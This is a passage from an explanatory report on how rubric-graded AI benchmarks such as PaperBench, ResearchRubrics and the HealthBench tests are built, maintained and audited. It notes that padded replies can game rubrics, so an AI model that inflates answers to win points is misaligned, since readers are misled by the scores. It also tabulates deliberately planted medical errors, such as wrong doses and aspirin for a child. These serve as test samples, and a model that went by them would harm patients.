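Retesting is expensive too, unlike on HealthBench. Running one agent on one paper costs about $400, so a single pass through all 20 costs about $9,300 with grading. OpenAI offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which uses only the code leaves, skips running the experiments, and costs $10 per paper to grade. But o1's scores on the two versions have a correlation of only 0.48. Code that looks right often doesn't produce the right results. Researchers with less money still use the cheaper version. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, tested its method on a preset part of it.

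### ResearchRubrics: 28 hours per question

*ResearchRubrics*, which Scale AI published in November 2025, tests systems that search the web and write long reports with sources. It has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per question. It took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question and 65 minutes per criterion.

The first of three experts wrote a question and a draft rubric. The second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and the third reviewed the result independently and made final changes. The experts did not use a language model to write or suggest criteria, because people who start from a model's draft may stick too closely to it.

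The 2,800 hours cover building the whole benchmark, including thinking of questions and reviewing them as well as writing criteria. They may also include the time nine annotators spent grading 303 reports to test the graders. If each report took three hours, grading would account for about 900 hours, leaving nearly 19 hours per question for the other work.

An "expert" in this project is someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. Participants worked only on subjects they knew, but they did not have to be specialists. One of the largest categories is historical analysis, and a historian might reasonably object to calling those rubrics expert-written. The project has only 101 questions because each one took a lot of work. A shortage of specialists can't be the main reason, since the definition of an expert is so broad.

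The best system in the test, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without. Graders matched the human annotators with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when it could also be partly met. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous, which may be true, but some of the drop comes simply from adding a third grade. If all grades are equally common, guessing scores about 0.5 with two grades and about 0.33 with three. The best agreement between humans was 12 to 17 points above the graders'.

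*ResearchRubrics* also tested two ways of changing the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each one raised agreement by one to three points. Having a model rewrite the criteria with more explanation lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The paper takes this as proof that automated expansion can't replace experts. But the annotators probably judged the original wording, so a grader could apply a rewritten criterion perfectly and still disagree with them. The result shows that the model's rewriting changed what the criteria meant, but not how well a model would write a rubric from scratch.

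### Can a model write the rubric?

Starace and colleagues tried generating rubrics with o1 and other models of early 2025. The models were good at summarising papers but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Checking a model's draft was also difficult because the rubric trees are so large.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, studied the question more systematically for tasks of this kind. They turned the rubrics into reference checklists and had two models write their own checklists under four set-ups. They compared the generated checklists with the reference ones by how similar they were in meaning and whether they gave the same attempts similar scores.

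The more elaborate set-ups made the scores match much better, and the best came close to the human baseline, but similarity of meaning improved less. As with the rubrics for clinical notes, different criteria can therefore produce similar scores, because almost any sensible set of checks will rank good attempts above bad ones.

Hong and colleagues found that the generated checklists were often too fine-grained, tended to give high scores, and adapted poorly to the paper's field. The first two faults may be connected. Suppose an attempt meets three of an expert's ten criteria and scores 30%. If a model adds ten easy checks, such as whether the code loads the data, and the attempt meets nine of them, the score rises to 60%. The third fault suggests that generated checklists are most likely to miss criteria that only a specialist in the field would think of. Because the study used checklists,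 it provides less evidence about whether a model can divide a paper into sensible branches and weight them. According to *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a model finds more of the experts' criteria when it builds a tree instead of a flat list.

A model-written rubric can give scores similar to an expert rubric's and still be a poor guide to improving answers. Skalnes and colleagues revised answers until they passed rubrics written by the model Qwen3.8-27B. The revised answers scored no higher on the experts' rubrics, even though the two sets of rubrics overlapped moderately and their scores were correlated.

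As a compromise, people can correct a rubric that a model has drafted. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of editing PowerPoint slides, six experts revised rubric trees drafted by models and then reviewed one another's versions. *SA-Bench* (2026) used a similar method for claims that a reproduction of a paper should satisfy. For one paper, reviewers deleted six of the model's 12 draft claims, merged some others and added two. Reviewers can delete a bad claim quickly, but to add a missing one they have to know the paper nearly as well as someone writing the claims from scratch.

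### What 20 papers can show

The time per rubric helps explain why tests of long tasks are small.

| Test | Tasks | Criteria per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 823 | 5 (median) | 0.6 per rubric |
| *ResearchRubrics* | 101 | 26 | 28, with the question |
| *PaperBench* | 20 | 416 | "many tens" |

Starace and colleagues agree that more papers would be better, but reply that the number of papers can be misleading because their agents face thousands of separate requirements. This is a good argument if the aim is to find out where an agent fails. Grades on hundreds of requirements can show that an agent writes plausible code but never runs the experiments, which a single mark for each paper would not show.

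The argument is much weaker if the aim is to predict how an agent will do on a new paper, because leaves from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. An agent that can't load the data may fail every experiment that uses it. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent criteria the results are worth:

effective number = all criteria ÷ (1 + (criteria per task − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two criteria from the same task. If r is 0.1 and every paper has 416 leaves, the 8,316 leaves carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. Doubling the leaves in every rubric would raise that number only to 198, while doubling the number of papers would raise it to 392.

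The published margins of error leave out most of this uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led at launch with 21.0%, plus or minus 0.8, and o1 scored 13.2%, plus or minus 0.3. If o1's margin reflected differences between papers, its scores on the 20 papers would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, which is implausible. The margins must mostly measure how much the average changes when the same agent tries the same papers again.

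If scores instead had a standard deviation of 15 points across papers, the standard error for 20 papers would be 15/√20, or 3.4 points. Claude's average on similar papers could then plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 28%. Halving that range would take 80 papers, and so 60 new rubrics. At 50 hours each, those rubrics would take about 3,000 hours to write. If authors agreed as often as before, getting them would also mean asking 126 authors.

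Comparisons between agents are somewhat safer, because all of them attempt the same papers and a hard paper lowers everyone's score. But the results also depend on how the agents are run. When OpenAI changed the instructions and stopped agents from finishing early, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, which reversed their order. The comparison with people is even weaker, because it covers only three papers and counts the best of three human attempts at each. On those papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. On *ResearchRubrics*, Gemini led OpenAI's system by 1.3 points. If scores on its 101 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, each average would have a standard error of about 2 points.

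ResearchQA is at the other extreme. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as having 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria each. Many of the criteria come from survey articles that experts wrote for other purposes. Assuming the same correlation of 0.1, the criteria are equivalent to about 97,000 independent ones. ResearchQA can therefore measure average performance on research questions far more precisely than *PaperBench*, but its short questions can't test whether an agent can keep a project going for 12 hours.

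Detailed rubrics for long tasks also work better for some qualities than others. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before seeing any AI-written paper on them. Grading with the rubrics matched all 41 of the experts' judgements on whether a paper had pursued the requested follow-up. On scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 89% of the experts' judgements, and agreement fell to 69%. One complaint they couldn't capture was that a paper did not guide the reader through its findings. The researchers leave such judgements to human reviewers.

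Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable grader needs less detailed leaves, so rubric writers could stop dividing the tree sooner and write less. *RECLAIM* (2026), another test of reproducing machine-learning papers, gives each attempt a single mark from 0 to 10 using one rubric for all papers, and counts 8 or more as a reproduction. Adding a paper requires a target result instead of hundreds of leaves. But the grader has to decide which departures from the original experiment matter, whereas *PaperBench* relied on each paper's authors to decide that.

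## Keeping criteria correct and difficult: HealthBench Professional and rubric audits

A medical rubric needs more upkeep than a *PaperBench* rubric. The findings of a machine-learning paper from 2024 won't change, so a *PaperBench* rubric that was right when the paper's author approved it is still right. In medicine, new evidence can make a criterion wrong, and a test can stop separating good models from bad ones. Other faults are in the rubric from the start but go unnoticed until someone audits it.

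### A smaller test for clinicians

OpenAI published HealthBench Professional in April 2026, about a year after HealthBench. It has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask a model for help with their work. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) count 1,135 criteria written and vetted by physicians, an average of 2.16 per conversation, compared with 11.45 in Farrow and colleagues' HealthBench sample. Their count for the whole of HealthBench gives the same average, with 57,237 rubric entries for 5,000 conversations. Shared criteria make up 14.1% of those entries.

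Short rubrics are much easier to maintain. At one minute per criterion, a physician could reread all of HealthBench Professional in 19 hours, but would need about 810 hours to reread HealthBench's 48,562 unique criteria. Grading also takes fewer verdicts, with 1,135 per pass compared with about 57,000 for HealthBench.

On the other hand, a single wrong verdict moves a reply's score by 50 points if the rubric has two equal criteria, compared with 9 points if it has eleven. Such errors also have fewer conversations over which to average out. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical tests and models, deals with this by having each model answer every conversation eight times. That takes about 9,100 verdicts, still less than a sixth of the number needed for one pass through HealthBench.

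A list of two criteria also covers less of what matters in a reply. The difference from HealthBench is smaller than it looks from the averages, though, because about a third of HealthBench Professional's criteria combine several requirements, listed after "at least one of the following" or "all of the following".

### Correcting for length

A long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. If a rubric gives points for six pieces of advice, a model that lists twenty will probably include more of the six than a model that picks the four most useful. Negative criteria offset this only if the extra material contains a fault that the physician listed. Padding usually does not lower the score, although it wastes the reader's time and can bury an urgent instruction.

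OpenAI now reports length-adjusted scores. To estimate how much length is worth, it ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains. A system card is the safety and testing report that a developer publishes with a model. The correction is:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (characters in the reply − 2,000) ÷ 500

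The rate is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gains points.

For example, GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2 on HealthBench, with replies averaging 4,222 characters. That is 2,222 characters over the limit, or 4.44 steps of 500. The correction is 4.44 × 2.99, or 13.3 points, so the adjusted score is 50.9. GPT-5 had a raw score of 63.1, but its replies averaged only 2,904 characters, so it loses 5.4 points and its adjusted score is 57.7. The correction turns GPT-5.1's lead of about one point into a deficit of almost seven.

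The low rate on HealthBench Professional may result from its short rubrics, which offer fewer points for additional content. On HealthBench Consensus, models already meet almost every criterion, so longer answers can hardly raise their scores.

The length correction penalizes 500 characters of useful warnings as much as 500 characters of padding. OpenAI also estimated the rates from its own models, and another company's model might use extra length better or worse. The linear formula fails for very short replies, because it would give an empty reply a bonus of 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on the Hard subset, before any penalties for omissions. Ignoring length would still be worse, because developers could then raise their scores by making their models wordier.

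### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives length-adjusted scores, with raw scores in brackets. The GPT-5 figures come from the GPT-5.5 card, and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on 22 September.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 46.2 (51.0) | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
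| HealthBench | 57.7 (63.1) | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.7 (41.6) | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (96.0) | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

From GPT-5 to Astra, the adjusted score rose by 18.5 points on HealthBench Professional and by 0.6 on HealthBench. A reader who saw only the raw HealthBench scores would think OpenAI's models had become worse at health questions.

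OpenAI believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. It says that gains on the newer test have predicted gains on its private tests much better than gains on HealthBench have, but the card gives no figures. *InclusionMed*, which provides some independent support, ran the same eight models, from Astra down to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, on eight candidate tests. It kept HealthBench Professional and dropped HealthBench, which separated the models too little.

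HealthBench scores have stalled below 60%, though tests usually stop being useful only when models score close to 100%. Some of the missing points may be for criteria that physicians would dispute, or for extras that a good short reply can leave out. If so, models can't earn those points by giving better medical advice. HealthBench Professional may reach a similar limit in a year or two if scores keep rising at the recent pace.

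For now, HealthBench Professional separates models well, especially within specialties. Among the ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed*, scores on psychiatry conversations ranged from 23.0 to 70.2. Their median score was 69.1 on patient communication and 47.0 on medical calculation. But the benchmark has only 525 conversations, so some of these categories must be small.

These scores also depend on the grader. The original HealthBench grader was GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to health questions, repeated part of OpenAI's check of that grader. Measured against 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707, while the physicians had 0.681 against one another. The Astra card's HealthBench section doesn't name the grader. By the time of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had already moved to an updated version of HealthBench and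 recalculated its older scores, so figures from different cards aren't always comparable.

The choice of grader can change a score by several points. Dixit and Hosseini had two models grade the same HealthBench Professional replies by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The replies scored 42.5 with Qwen3.8 27B as the grader and 46.1 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Errors in running a test can also change scores. According to Vellum, an AI software company, OpenAI's launch figure for Astra was 63.4. A September correction of what OpenAI called a misconfiguration raised it to 64.7.

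### Eight ways a rubric can fail

A rubric can be medically correct and still measure the quality of answers poorly. In April 2026, Qi and colleagues at Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training and test data, published RIFT, a list of eight such faults. They based it on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models.

The low-signal example below is invented. The others come from a later version of the work, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

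| Fault | Meaning | Task and faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The wording leaves the standard to the grader | Summarise a study: 10 points if the summary is clear and detailed enough |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | Summarise an article: 10 points for being clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | Add up 30 invoices: 10 points if the totals are correct, with no totals given |
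| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion demands something the task doesn't call for | Write a haiku about winter: 5 points for five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers a clear requirement | Write a 200-word email with a subject line: points only for tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | Make a recommendation: points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
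| Low-signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | Plan meals for a diabetic: points for mentioning diabetes and listing meals |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | Write an essay: 5 points each for clear writing, clear prose and being easy to understand |

Several of these faults appear in rubrics written by well-qualified experts. HealthBench's haemophilia criterion is ungrounded because it asks for "specific dosing" without stating the dose. The four privacy criteria in *PRBench*'s wiretapping rubric are redundant because they overlap.

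The newer version of RIFT lists nine rubric faults. It separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low-signal" and adds "miscalibrated weighting", where the points don't reflect what matters. In one example, a memo has to recommend whether to freeze a project for outside review. The rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, the headings and an error figure, but only 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that gets the recommendation wrong can score 15/16, or 94%.

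Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to the less essential criteria. But the panel that decided which criteria were essential consisted of five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5. The result may show that the experts weighted those rubrics wrongly, or only that their judgment differed from a language model's. Human specialists would have to rate the same criteria to settle this.

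### An audit of three medical tests

Dixit and Hosseini audited HealthBench Professional for the original eight faults. They used GPT-5.4 to check every criterion and every rubric, and repeated the search with four other model set-ups.

| Fault | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by most of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
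| Non-atomic | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of rubrics | 89.1% |

The table is only weak evidence that more than half of the physicians' criteria require the wrong thing, because no person checked the flags and the models hardly agreed on which criteria were faulty. Their average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models agreed closely when they graded replies against the criteria, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

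Other evidence suggests that language models find too many faults of this kind. Aich and colleagues planted faults in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each altered version. It was right 56.7% of the time across the altered rubrics and the 60 originals, but it labelled only 18% of the originals as sound. It caught every rubric with misaligned criteria, but two out of three rubrics it labelled as misaligned had a different fault or none.

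Medicine probably makes this worse. RIFT counts a criterion as misaligned or rigid if it demands something that the user's request neither states nor reasonably implies. Doctors' criteria often reward advice the user didn't think to ask for, such as to call an ambulance. A model could easily mark such a criterion as faulty even when it is the most valuable one in the rubric. The high figure for missing criteria is easier to believe, since a rubric with two items must leave out a lot.

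### Splitting bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether one fault, bundling, changes scores. They split each bundled criterion's points equally among its listed items and had the same grader mark the same replies again.

Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for at least one of three pieces of advice. A reply with one of them earns all 6 points, but only 2 if the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each. If the original criterion instead requires all three pieces, a reply with two of them earns nothing before the split and 4 points after it. Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one" criteria and raise them on "all" criteria.

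Both predictions held. In conversations that contained a bundle, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the models used, and splitting the "all" criteria raised it by 18.9 points. A grader that had become stricter or more lenient would have moved both scores in the same direction. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores on the whole test by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

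The haemophilia reply, for example, recommended factor replacement without a dose and so earned none of the 8 points for a two-part criterion. If the two parts had been scored separately, at 4 points each, the reply would have scored 1/25, or 4%, instead of −12%.

Splitting bundled criteria has the opposite effect when they are penalties. A penalty for making at least one of three mistakes applies in full after a single mistake, so splitting it makes the deduction smaller. In MentalHealthBench, an OpenAI test with 1,215 conversations, 53% of the "at least one" bundles are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting the bundles in MentalHealthBench raised most scores slightly. On *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose rubrics a model writes from physicians' replies, the effect was less than one point.

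Dixit and Hosseini advise test-makers to split every bundled criterion into separate items. This is often sensible when a criterion requires all of its parts, though some requirements are useful only together. It is often a mistake when a criterion requires at least one. If any of three antibiotics would be suitable, a doctor who names one has answered the question, but a split rubric would give the most points to a reply that lists all three. Splitting would also make the length problem worse. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physician may have intended the original wording and that clinicians would have to decide which version is better.

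### Testing a rubric on real attempts

Some gaps are hard to see by reading a rubric, however carefully. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, illustrate this with an invented spreadsheet task. A user asks for a Total column on the Q3 sheet and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria:

1. The Q3 sheet has a new column called Total.
2. In every row, the total is correct for the months shown.
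3. The other sheets are the same as before.

Comparing three attempts reveals gaps in the criteria. The first attempt puts a formula in each row. The second calculates the same numbers and pastes them in as fixed values. Both meet all three criteria, but if someone later corrects a monthly figure, only the first attempt's totals will update. The third attempt also uses formulas, but it changes the style of a heading on another sheet. Graders may disagree about whether that counts as a change to the sheet.

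The first two attempts show that a criterion is missing, and the third shows that an existing one is too vague. Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that looks for both problems. It also looks for unfair criteria, which fail good attempts, and for criteria on which every attempt gets the same verdict. The last kind may still be worth keeping. For example, every attempt may leave the other sheets alone today, but a later model might change them.

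They tested the system on 259 spreadsheet tasks that already had an automatic checker. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original file alone passed 42.6%. The system could also see how the reference solution differed from the original file, so the improvement may not come from comparing attempts alone. Revising the rubrics in response to a single attempt made no difference to the grading.

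Attempts by three different models were more revealing. AI agents reviewed 19 of the revisions that only these attempts had prompted, and judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful. The agents also found mistakes in the reference solutions for 11 of the tasks. The method's main weakness is that comparing attempts won't reveal something they all overlook, and some revisions made a rubric accept an error that all three models had made.

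A medical version would still need clinicians, because only they can judge whether it matters that one reply mentions kidney function and another doesn't, whereas a spreadsheet checker can show that two totals differ. But reacting to a difference is probably easier than thinking of every criterion in advance. The clinicians who wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe's notes worked partly this way, reading several notes before writing any criteria.

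### Linking criteria to dated guidelines

A criterion that was correct when audited can also become wrong later. Suppose a physician wrote a criterion in 2025 that gives 8 points for recommending a screening test from age 50, and a new guideline then lowers the age to 45. A model that gives the new advice misses the 8 points, while a model that gives the old advice still gets them. To correct this, someone has to notice the change and find every criterion it affects.

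Mutisya and colleagues, who criticized HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion, proposed tying criteria to version-controlled clinical guidelines, so that each criterion would belong to a particular edition of a guideline. Borgohain and Mariathas cite them as also suggesting that relying on opinion may increase disagreement between physicians.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links its criteria to about 40,000 documents, ranked in three tiers. National and international guidelines and official safety documents come first, then consensus statements by professional bodies, then textbooks and approved hospital procedures. Each medical criterion has a record with details such as the document's publisher, year and version, the exact passage, the patients it applies to and the region.

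When a guideline changes, a test-maker can use such records to find every criterion that depends on it. In the screening example, a physician would need to review perhaps a dozen criteria instead of thousands. The records also help with disputes, because a critic can check whether the cited passage supports the criterion. But a physician still has to rewrite the outdated criteria, and the records won't help with evidence that no guideline has adopted yet.

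The main objection is that guidelines don't settle every case. They describe typical patients, but a real patient may have three diseases whose guidelines conflict, or may live where the recommended drug isn't available. Many criteria aren't covered by any guideline. For example, no guideline specifies how plainly to word a reply for a frightened parent, or how many points to deduct for putting the warning last.

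Written standards don't guarantee agreement either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of only 0.28 despite detailed written criteria. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed more when a conversation lacked information, while mixed medical evidence made no difference. Linking criteria to guidelines is a good way to keep medical facts up to date, but it will probably do little to reduce disagreement, because a guideline can't supply missing details such as a child's age.

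### Renewing the questions

*LiveMedBench* avoids some of this upkeep by adding new cases every week. Its system collects discussions in English and Chinese from four online medical communities and keeps only those in which a verified physician has replied. By February 2026 it had 2,756 cases, none older than January 2023.

Two models prepare each case in three steps. The first step extracts the patient's details, the question and the physician's advice. The second step checks that the question makes clinical sense and that the patient has given more than half of the information needed to answer it. It also compares each piece of advice with guidelines and research articles, and discards the whole case if the evidence contradicts any of the advice. The third step removes cases with details that don't appear in the original discussion. The smaller of the two models, Qwen3-4B, then turns the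 advice into about six criteria per case, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies.

This needs very little new expert time, because the physicians have already written their replies for other reasons. But a reply on a forum may be short, and a model that gives different but equally good advice won't get credit for it. That could be one reason the best of 38 models scored only 39.2%. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases, which is small for a test in which models write all the criteria.

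The evidence check may also make it harder to stay current. If a physician follows a new recommendation that the reference documents don't yet include, the system may flag a contradiction and discard the case. Adding new questions doesn't correct old ones either, so a rubric based on a reply from 2023 keeps that year's advice until someone reviews it.

Renewing a benchmark helps with leaked questions. HealthBench has been public since May 2025, so later models may have seen its conversations and criteria in training. Yan and colleagues found that 84% of models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended, which they attribute to the models having seen the older cases. But giving the models access to medical references recovered much of the drop, which suggests that a lack of recent knowledge explains at least as much of it as memorised answers do.

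Physicians can renew a test themselves, but it takes many of them. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from recent case reports and updated twice a year. It has 1,407 reports and 6,605 questions, and 239 physicians helped to make it, nearly as many as the 262 who worked on HealthBench. If each update needs even a quarter as many, the test will need about 120 physicians every year.

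## Medical errors that rubrics do not register

Even if every criterion in a rubric is correct and up to date, an answer can contain a dangerous mistake without losing points. Farrow and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a medical answer, one with a safe instruction and the other with a dose a hundred times too high. The same model, grading both against the same rubric, gives them indistinguishable scores.

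To find out how often this happens, they took answers to questions from three medical tests, planted one error in each answer, and compared the scores before and after. Since nothing else changes, a difference in score can come only from the error or from inconsistency in the grader.

### Planting one error in an answer

Farrow and colleagues drew 13 kinds of error from published studies of medical chatbots and revised the list with a panel of clinicians. The last column shows how often clinical reviewers thought each kind of error could change a patient's diagnosis or management.

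| Error | Example | Could change care |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache | 100% |
| Wrong threshold | A blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80 | 100% |
| Under-triage | Telling someone with chest pain to wait a few hours | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | Surgery for acute diverticulitis | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | Isotretinoin for a pregnant patient | 94% |
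| Omission | Leaving out a critical step or safeguard | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Diabetes as the likely cause of stomach pain | 78% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adding possible chronic lung disease to a case of pneumonia, without tests | 72% |
| Over-triage | Sending someone with a tension headache to hospital for a possible stroke | 72% |
| Overconfidence | "The condition is definitely cancer" | 67% |
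| Overgeneralisation | Applying a result from severe, treatment-resistant depression to all depression | 67% |
| Failure to seek information | Claiming to know enough when a test or a question is needed | 56% |
| Invented evidence | Citing a study that doesn't exist | 50% |

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models judged which types of error each answer could contain, since an answer that mentions no drug can't give a wrong dose. If both agreed on an error, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted it without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the edit was small, allowing a wrong dose, for example, to replace at most six tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model checked that the error was of the intended type, that it could plausibly affect the patient's care, and that the text still read naturally. Failed edits were retried once. The process produced 1,921 pairs of original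 and edited answers from HealthBench, 1,723 from HealthBench Professional and 2,700 from LiveMedBench.

The reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two of them examined each of 117 HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of the reviews they said the error could change diagnosis or management. One altered answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected, and one of them, a medical student, identified the danger as Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness that aspirin can trigger in children.

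The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of pairs. That is hardly better than chance, because two people who each said yes at random 80.3% of the time would agree on about 68%. Most of the disagreement came from four kinds of error (invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage), on which reviewers agreed on only 36% of pairs, compared with 84% for the other nine kinds. In one case, the planted error was an invented study supporting a figure about hair transplants that was already correct. A doctor thought the invented study might persuade a patient to have the operation, while a physiotherapist thought the patient could still make an informed decision.

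The reviewers saw the altered words highlighted and had to say only whether care *could* change, so 80.3% is probably an overestimate. But in every review of a wrong dose, a wrong threshold or under-triage, the reviewer said it could, so those errors are the fairest test of a rubric.

### How often the score fell

| Test | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
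|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common outcome on all three tests. On HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics have only about two criteria each, the score stayed the same in nine out of ten cases.

In some pairs, the original answer probably scored higher by chance. When Farrow and colleagues had the same model regrade the same HealthBench answers on another day, 13% of the pairs changed outcome. The altered answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs. If the grader's inconsistency is equally likely to favour either answer, the original should have scored higher by chance in about as many. Subtracting such chance results leaves about 20% of errors that really lowered the score on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench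 Professional. These estimates are rough because a planted error can also earn points. For example, needless advice to call an ambulance might satisfy a criterion about emergencies.

A better grader helps somewhat. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an AUROC of 0.656, against 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.608 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader. Gemini was far better than GPT-4.1 at penalising additional diagnoses (0.780 against 0.512), but all three graders scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on wrong thresholds.

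Errors were also harder to detect in better answers. The AUROC was 0.664 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model that scores only 18.5% on HealthBench, and 0.608 for o3, which scores about 61%. This is partly because o3 writes longer answers, in which errors lower the score less often. Farrow and colleagues estimate that length explains 35% to 43% of the gap and are still investigating the rest. o3 dates from early 2025, so if the pattern continues, rubrics will register even fewer errors in the answers of current models.

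All these percentages depend on how the errors were inserted. The model that inserted them had no information about which points the physician considered important, so many may be in side remarks. A model's own mistakes could more often concern the central question, and rubrics would then register more of them, because physicians' criteria are most likely to cover that question. Nobody verified the original answers, so some pairs may compare an answer with one error to an answer with two. The sample of 500 HealthBench questions is a smaller concern, because the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs only from 0.571 to 0.628.

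### Why rubrics catch under-triage but miss wrong doses

The original answer won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. For six kinds, including wrong doses and thresholds, HealthBench's rubrics did not do significantly better than chance. The last column below gives the share of altered answers for which the rubric had no task-specific criterion about the altered content.

| Error (HealthBench) | Original scored higher | Tie | No relevant criterion |
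|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage | 46.6% | 41.8% | 47% |
| Omission | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |

A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can expect a good answer to mention emergency care, but can't predict that one model will also give a blood-pressure target, and so has no reason to include the correct number. When Farrow and colleagues split answers into factual claims for a later experiment, the answers with a wrong dose or threshold contained about 36 claims each. HealthBench's rubrics average about 11 criteria, some of which concern things the answer leaves out.

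Farrow and colleagues had three models label which task-specific criteria were relevant to each planted error, then calculated a paired AUROC for individual criteria instead of whole scores. The AUROC was 0.61 for relevant criteria, 0.54 for HealthBench's shared criteria and 0.51, practically chance, for task-specific criteria unrelated to the error. Relevant criteria had a larger advantage over shared criteria when the error was a wrong threshold (0.64 versus 0.50). A shared criterion that asks for accuracy in general relies on the grader to notice that a number is wrong.

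Still, 0.61 is low for criteria that address the altered content. It means the original answer did better on such a criterion only about 22 percentage points more often than the altered answer did. One reason is that the labelling rule counted a criterion as relevant to a wrong dose if it referred to the drug. "Recommends paracetamol for the fever" would qualify, though an answer can meet it at any dose. The precision of criteria seems to matter nearly as much as coverage, which Farrow and colleagues call the main limit on what rubrics can detect. For example, only 35% of omissions lacked a relevant criterion, yet most omissions left the score unchanged, perhaps because another sentence in the answer still satisfied the criterion.

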